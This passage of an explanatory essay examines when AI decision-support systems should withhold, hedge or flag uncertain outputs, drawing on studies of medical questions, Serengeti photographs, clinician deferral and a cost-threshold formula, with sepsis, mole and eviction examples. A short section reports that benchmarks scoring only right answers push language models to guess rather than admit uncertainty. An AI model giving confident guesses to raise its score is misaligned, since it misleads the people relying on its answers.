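How well reviewers catch errors also depends on the kind of error. A false alarm gives a reviewer something to inspect, while a missed disease or an omitted warning does not. In the Korean retinal study, doctors corrected most of the software's false alarms for diabetic retinopathy but only about half of its misses. A clinic that mainly wants to avoid unnecessary treatment therefore has a better case for relying on such reviewers than one that mainly wants to avoid missing disease.

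## Can an uncertain output be worse than none?

In the skin disease study, doctors gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted. Most of these doctors would presumably have kept their answers if they hadn't seen the AI's. This is a reason to withhold doubtful outputs from everyone, including reviewers.

The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People move towards an output they see, even one that the system marks as doubtful.
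2. Outputs with low confidence scores are often wrong.
3. Without the output, people would do something better, such as look at the case afresh or ask a professional.
4. A wrong output does more harm than a right one does good.

If all these premises hold in a case, the system should withhold its output. But each one holds only in some settings.

### Whether people follow a doubtful output

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Some saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had produced in July 2023, and others had no AI. By design, four of Copilot's answers were right and four were wrong. For some participants, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

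People without the AI gave the same answer as Copilot 58% of the time. People who saw Copilot's answers matched them 81% of the time when none were hedged, 73% when the answer had a first-person hedge, and 71% when it had an impersonal one. Hedging therefore reduced the answers' influence, but more than half of the increase over 58% remained.

The table shows how often people ended up with the right answer. The last column, calculated from these results, gives the accuracy the AI would need for people to do better with its answers than with no AI.

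| What people saw | Right when Copilot was right | Right when Copilot was wrong | AI accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |
| Answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 75% |
| Answer with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% | 53% |
| Answer with an impersonal hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% | 76% |

When the AI didn't hedge, a right answer raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 31.7, so the gains and losses cancel out when the AI is right about 75% of the time. With a first-person hedge, they cancel out at 53%. This weakens the argument that an uncertain output can be worse than none, because a calibrated system's preferred answer to a yes-or-no question is right at least half the time, and even at 50% the hedged answer would have lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

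The impersonal hedge did not have this advantage, because it also made people less likely to accept correct answers. These estimates are rough, since they rest on eight questions and an exploratory analysis. The results across all questions are more reliable. People whose AI used first-person hedges got 73% right, compared with 64% for those whose AI did not hedge and 74% for those without AI. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future, which matters to a company deciding whether to add them.

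In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), another experiment with medical questions, many participants checked the AI's answers even when the screen showed no sign of uncertainty, because they knew that such systems make mistakes. Others simply trusted the AI.

An uncertain output can do harm even when professionals change their judgement only slightly in response. Radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI too little weight, yet its uncertain predictions still made them less accurate.

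### How often doubtful outputs are wrong

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) uses photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The task is to tell whether a photograph contains an animal, which may be far away or well camouflaged. The study's software was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept. On the 1% or so that it deferred, it was right 57.7% of the time, only a little better than a coin toss.

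That alone does not justify withholding the label, because the people who take over may also find the photographs hard. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 members of the public 80 deferred photographs, half of which the software had mislabelled. Without seeing the software's label, people were right on 66% of the photographs it had labelled correctly and 51% of those it had mislabelled.

Because of this overlap, a wrong label hurts people's accuracy more than a right label helps it. When the software was right, most people already agreed with it, so seeing the label raised their accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. When it was wrong, more people were undecided, and the label lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. The software would need to be right about 63% of the time for its label to help. At its accuracy of 57.7% on deferred photographs, showing the label would lower people's accuracy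 by about 0.7 points, so withholding it is slightly better here.

A low score also does not always mean the output is probably wrong. For example, GPT-5 probably answered many of the Indian medical entrance questions correctly while stating a confidence below 80%. And when there are dozens of possible answers, one with a 40% chance of being right may be much better than anything the user would think of.

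A system can often replace a doubtful answer with a vaguer one that is more likely to be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that a model should give the most useful response it has enough confidence in. In the Boston trial of AMIE, for example, the right diagnosis was on the list far more often than it was first, so the list might be safe enough to show even where the first diagnosis alone is not. But a list can also make people more likely to follow wrong advice, as it did with radiologists.

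### What people do without an answer

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without the AI searched the internet for 93% of the questions, while people who saw its unhedged answers did so for 19%. Those without the AI were also faster, taking about 1.6 minutes per question compared with 2.1. The AI's answers had replaced a better method, but this result depends on the AI being wrong half the time. An AI that was right on 90% of such questions would probably have beaten the search.

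Researchers who simulate deferral usually assume that people told that the AI has withheld its output will act as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians made treatment decisions for written cases based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Such a patient may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these or none. Each disease has its own treatment, so every case required three decisions.

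Each clinician first handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction. The researchers also withheld a few correct predictions, about 11% of all those withheld, to imitate an imperfect system. The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold the AI's prediction.

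| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld, with a message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the rise in unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may well be worse than an unneeded one.

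Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had all ticked a box to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diseases with visible predictions came to mind more easily than the others.

Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference from the other two rows. It cannot explain why the two AI groups missed treatments equally often, because the researchers assigned clinicians to those groups at random. The experiment also favored withholding in one respect, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong. A hospital would have to rely on confidence scores, so it would still show clinicians some wrong predictions with high scores and would withhold more correct ones.

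Experience with decision support tools may reduce the harm from withholding. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such a tool at work, withholding raised missed treatments by 2 percentage points over the level without AI, compared with 13 points among the rest. The experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, so familiarity with AI may not be the reason for the difference.

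In some places, patients have to travel a long way if an AI system gives no output. In 2020 Beede and colleagues described how Google's software for diabetic eye screening worked in 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the software rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade, sometimes because the room's lighting was bad. The clinics had to refer these patients to a specialist elsewhere, and the trip could make them miss a day's work. Nurses believed they could read some of the rejected images themselves.

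It was right for the software to give no result for unreadable photographs, because those patients may have serious disease. Their journeys resulted from how the cases were handled afterwards. If a specialist had reviewed the rejected photographs remotely, some patients could have had a result without travelling. A clinic that plans to withhold outputs therefore has to decide in advance who will take the cases, and take into account the time this will require of patients.

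Other people have no professional to turn to. Some patients have no regular doctor, and many tenants facing eviction cannot pay a lawyer. For them, the alternative to an uncertain answer may be a search engine, a relative's advice or nothing. An answer is therefore more valuable to them, but also more dangerous if it is wrong, because nobody will correct it.

### When answering pays

How sure a system should be before it answers depends on what errors cost and on what happens without an answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *k*, and giving no answer is worth *u*. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, giving it is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average. Answering pays when this is more than *u*, that is, when

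*p* > (*u* + *k*)/(1 + *k*)

The table uses *k* = 3, so that a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good.

| What happens without an answer | *u* | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| The user gains and loses nothing | 0 | 75% |
| The user gets some help elsewhere | 0.2 | 80% |
| The user loses something by waiting | −0.5 | 62.5% |
| The user is as badly off as with a wrong answer | −3 | 0% |

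The last row is the extreme case of having nobody to ask. If giving no answer is as bad as giving a wrong one, any answer with a chance of being right is worth giving. But as errors become more harmful, the alternative affects the threshold less. With *k* = 99, the threshold is 99% when *u* is 0 and 98.5% when *u* is −0.5.

If a person answers whenever the system withholds its output, the formula gives the same result as the earlier rule for when a review is worth its cost. Suppose *k* is 3, the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and a review costs 0.1. Then *u* is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the system should answer only when it is more than 87.5% likely to be right.

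The formula assumes that the user acts on the answer. A user who trusts the system completely bears the full loss from a wrong answer. If the user sees a hedge and looks the matter up, the loss is smaller, which lowers *k* and therefore the threshold.

The same reasoning applies to the tests that developers use to compare language models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the formula, *k* and *u* are then both 0, so a model should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who choose the models with the highest scores therefore favour those that guess.

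In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. With *u* = 0, the formula becomes *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*), so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is 1, 75% when it is 3, and 90% when it is 9. (The 2025 version prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Some school exams have long used similar penalties to discourage guessing.

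They tested four leading models from 2025 on 4,326 obscure factual questions. In one version, the model answered each question twice and gave its answer only if it judged the two attempts consistent. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how this affected two of the models when the questions did not mention a penalty.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score if an error costs 3 |
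|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, usual answers | 49% | 44% | 7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5, only if two attempts agree | 42% | 14% | 44% | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, usual answers | 71% | 28% | 1% | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, only if two attempts agree | 61% | 9% | 30% | 0.3 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors but also some right answers, so a developer who looks only at the share of right answers would reject it. With a penalty of 3, Gemini 3 Pro was slightly worse than a system that never answers, and the check made it useful. The same check only brought GPT-5 level with such a system.

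When the models were told the penalty was 3 or 9 but had no consistency check, all four scored below zero. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. A clinic or legal service should therefore use a threshold that it has tested on its own questions, rather than rely on an instruction such as "answer only if you are sure".

It must also choose *k* and *u* itself, since patients and clients rarely state how certain they want an answer to be. Kalai and colleagues note that the harm of an error depends on the situation, and compare making up what an acronym stands for with giving the wrong weight limit for a lift. A single penalty for a whole service would be too strict for some questions and too lax for others.

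K Health, a US company that provides online medical care, already has a rule of this kind. Its software questions the patient and shows the doctor a suggested diagnosis and treatment only when it is confident enough. In a 2025 study by Zeltzer and colleagues, physicians reviewed 461 online urgent-care visits and rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits, compared with 67% for the treating doctors' decisions. This supports showing the confident recommendations but gives no evidence about the withheld ones, because the study included only visits for which the AI had made a recommendation.

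### Showing the flag without the answer

Between showing a doubtful output and hiding everything, the system can flag the case as uncertain but withhold its answer. Bondi and colleagues compared these options by varying what people saw beside each deferred photograph. The figures for the column with the label shown are calculated from the published averages.

| | Software's label hidden | Software's label shown |
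|---|---|---|
| No note about deferral | 58.4% right | about 56% right |
| Note that the software deferred | 61.9% right | about 59% right |

People did best when they knew the software had deferred but did not see its label. Bondi and colleagues think being told about the deferral made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder.

This effect might fade in daily use. Each participant saw some photographs with the note and others without it, so the note made certain photographs stand out. In a queue of only deferred cases, every case would carry the note and none would stand out. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their exact results would hold for other tasks or for experts. Two wildlife specialists who took the same test also did better with the note, but two people are very weak evidence.

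The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues got a similar note and missed more treatments than they had without AI. One difference is that each Serengeti photograph needed a single decision, so hiding the label left people with only the photograph. A clinician might see scores for heart failure and lung disease next to a gap for pneumonia, and could mistake the gap for a low score. A hospital could withhold all three predictions when one is doubtful, or replace the gap with an instruction to assess the patient for pneumonia. Either would be worth testing before anyone relies on it.

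Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, took the opposite approach, which they call guided deferral. Their system passes the model's output to the reviewer along with the doubtful case. A small language model checks whether reports of spinal scans describe a narrowing at a particular place in the spine. For a deferred case, it gives a probability, the best reason to think the narrowing is present and the best reason to think it is not.

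In a pilot, 20 biomedical researchers who did not specialise in spinal disorders judged the 30 cases where the model was least certain. They answered each case first. If they disagreed with the model, they then saw its guidance and could change their answer. All 20 improved, and on average their final answers were more accurate than the model's. They were more likely to change their answers when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they chose when to change better than they would have by following it blindly.

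The pilot had no group that reconsidered its answers without guidance, so some of the improvement may come simply from taking a second look. People who made the same mistake as the model never got that second look. Even so, the result suggests why showing a doubtful output helped here but did harm in the Serengeti. The researchers could check the model's reasons against the wording of the full report, whereas a label alone on a blurred photograph gives people nothing to check.

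For a professional reviewer, the best arrangement is probably to show the case and the flag first, and the model's answer and reasons only after the reviewer has made a judgement. This lets the reviewer look at the case afresh, as those who favour withholding the answer assume reviewers can. However, judging first did not fully protect the doctors in the skin disease study.

A flag alone is much less useful to a patient or a tenant, who cannot assess the case and may not know whom to ask. If a service withholds an answer from a lay user, it should at least tell them where to get one and how soon they need it. If it has nowhere to send them, a clearly hedged answer or a more cautious one may be better than none.

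### A sepsis alert, a mole and a court deadline

The following cases use invented numbers to show how the argument works out in practice.

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill quickly. Suppose a hospital's system gives a patient a 15% chance of having it. An alert would be a false alarm 85% of the time, so a rule against showing outputs that are probably wrong would suppress it. That rule makes sense only if staff would do something better without the alert, and here they may have no reason to look at the patient before the next round. A false alarm also does little harm compared with the benefit of a correct alert. If the harm is a twentieth of the benefit and silence counts as 0, alerting is better than silence when the probability of sepsis is above about 5%.

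If the ward already gets so many alerts that nurses have begun to ignore them, each further false alarm makes the next real one easier to miss. If that raises the harm of a false alarm to a quarter of the benefit of a correct alert, the threshold rises to 20% and the system should not alert anyone at 15%. When the system cannot calculate a risk because a blood test is missing, it should display a message saying so, since staff could mistake an empty field for low risk.

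Someone photographs a mole on their arm, and an app is 70% sure that it is harmless. If the mole is harmless, saying so saves a visit to the doctor. If it is a melanoma, calling it harmless could delay treatment for months. Suppose the harm of that delay is 100 times the benefit of a saved visit. The app should then call the mole harmless only if it is at least 99% sure. Even if a long wait for a dermatologist makes the harm of having no answer five times that benefit, the threshold only falls to 94%, still well above 70%.

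The argument for withholding is strongest here, but it applies only to the reassurance. A 30% chance of melanoma is a very good reason to see a doctor, and the app should tell the user to do so. If it displayed nothing, the user might assume it had found nothing wrong.

Finally, suppose a tenant without a lawyer has until tomorrow to respond to an eviction claim and asks which form to file. If she files nothing, the court may decide against her without a hearing. The system is 70% sure of its answer. With *k* = 3 and *u* = −0.5, the threshold is 62.5%, so the system should answer, state its confidence level and give her the court office's phone number. If an adviser could take her call this afternoon, *u* might be 0.2. The threshold would then be 80%, and the system should put her through to the adviser.

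What the system is uncertain about also matters. If it cannot determine whether the deadline is tomorrow or next week, it should advise her to file tomorrow, because filing early would do little harm, whereas she could lose her home if she missed the deadline.
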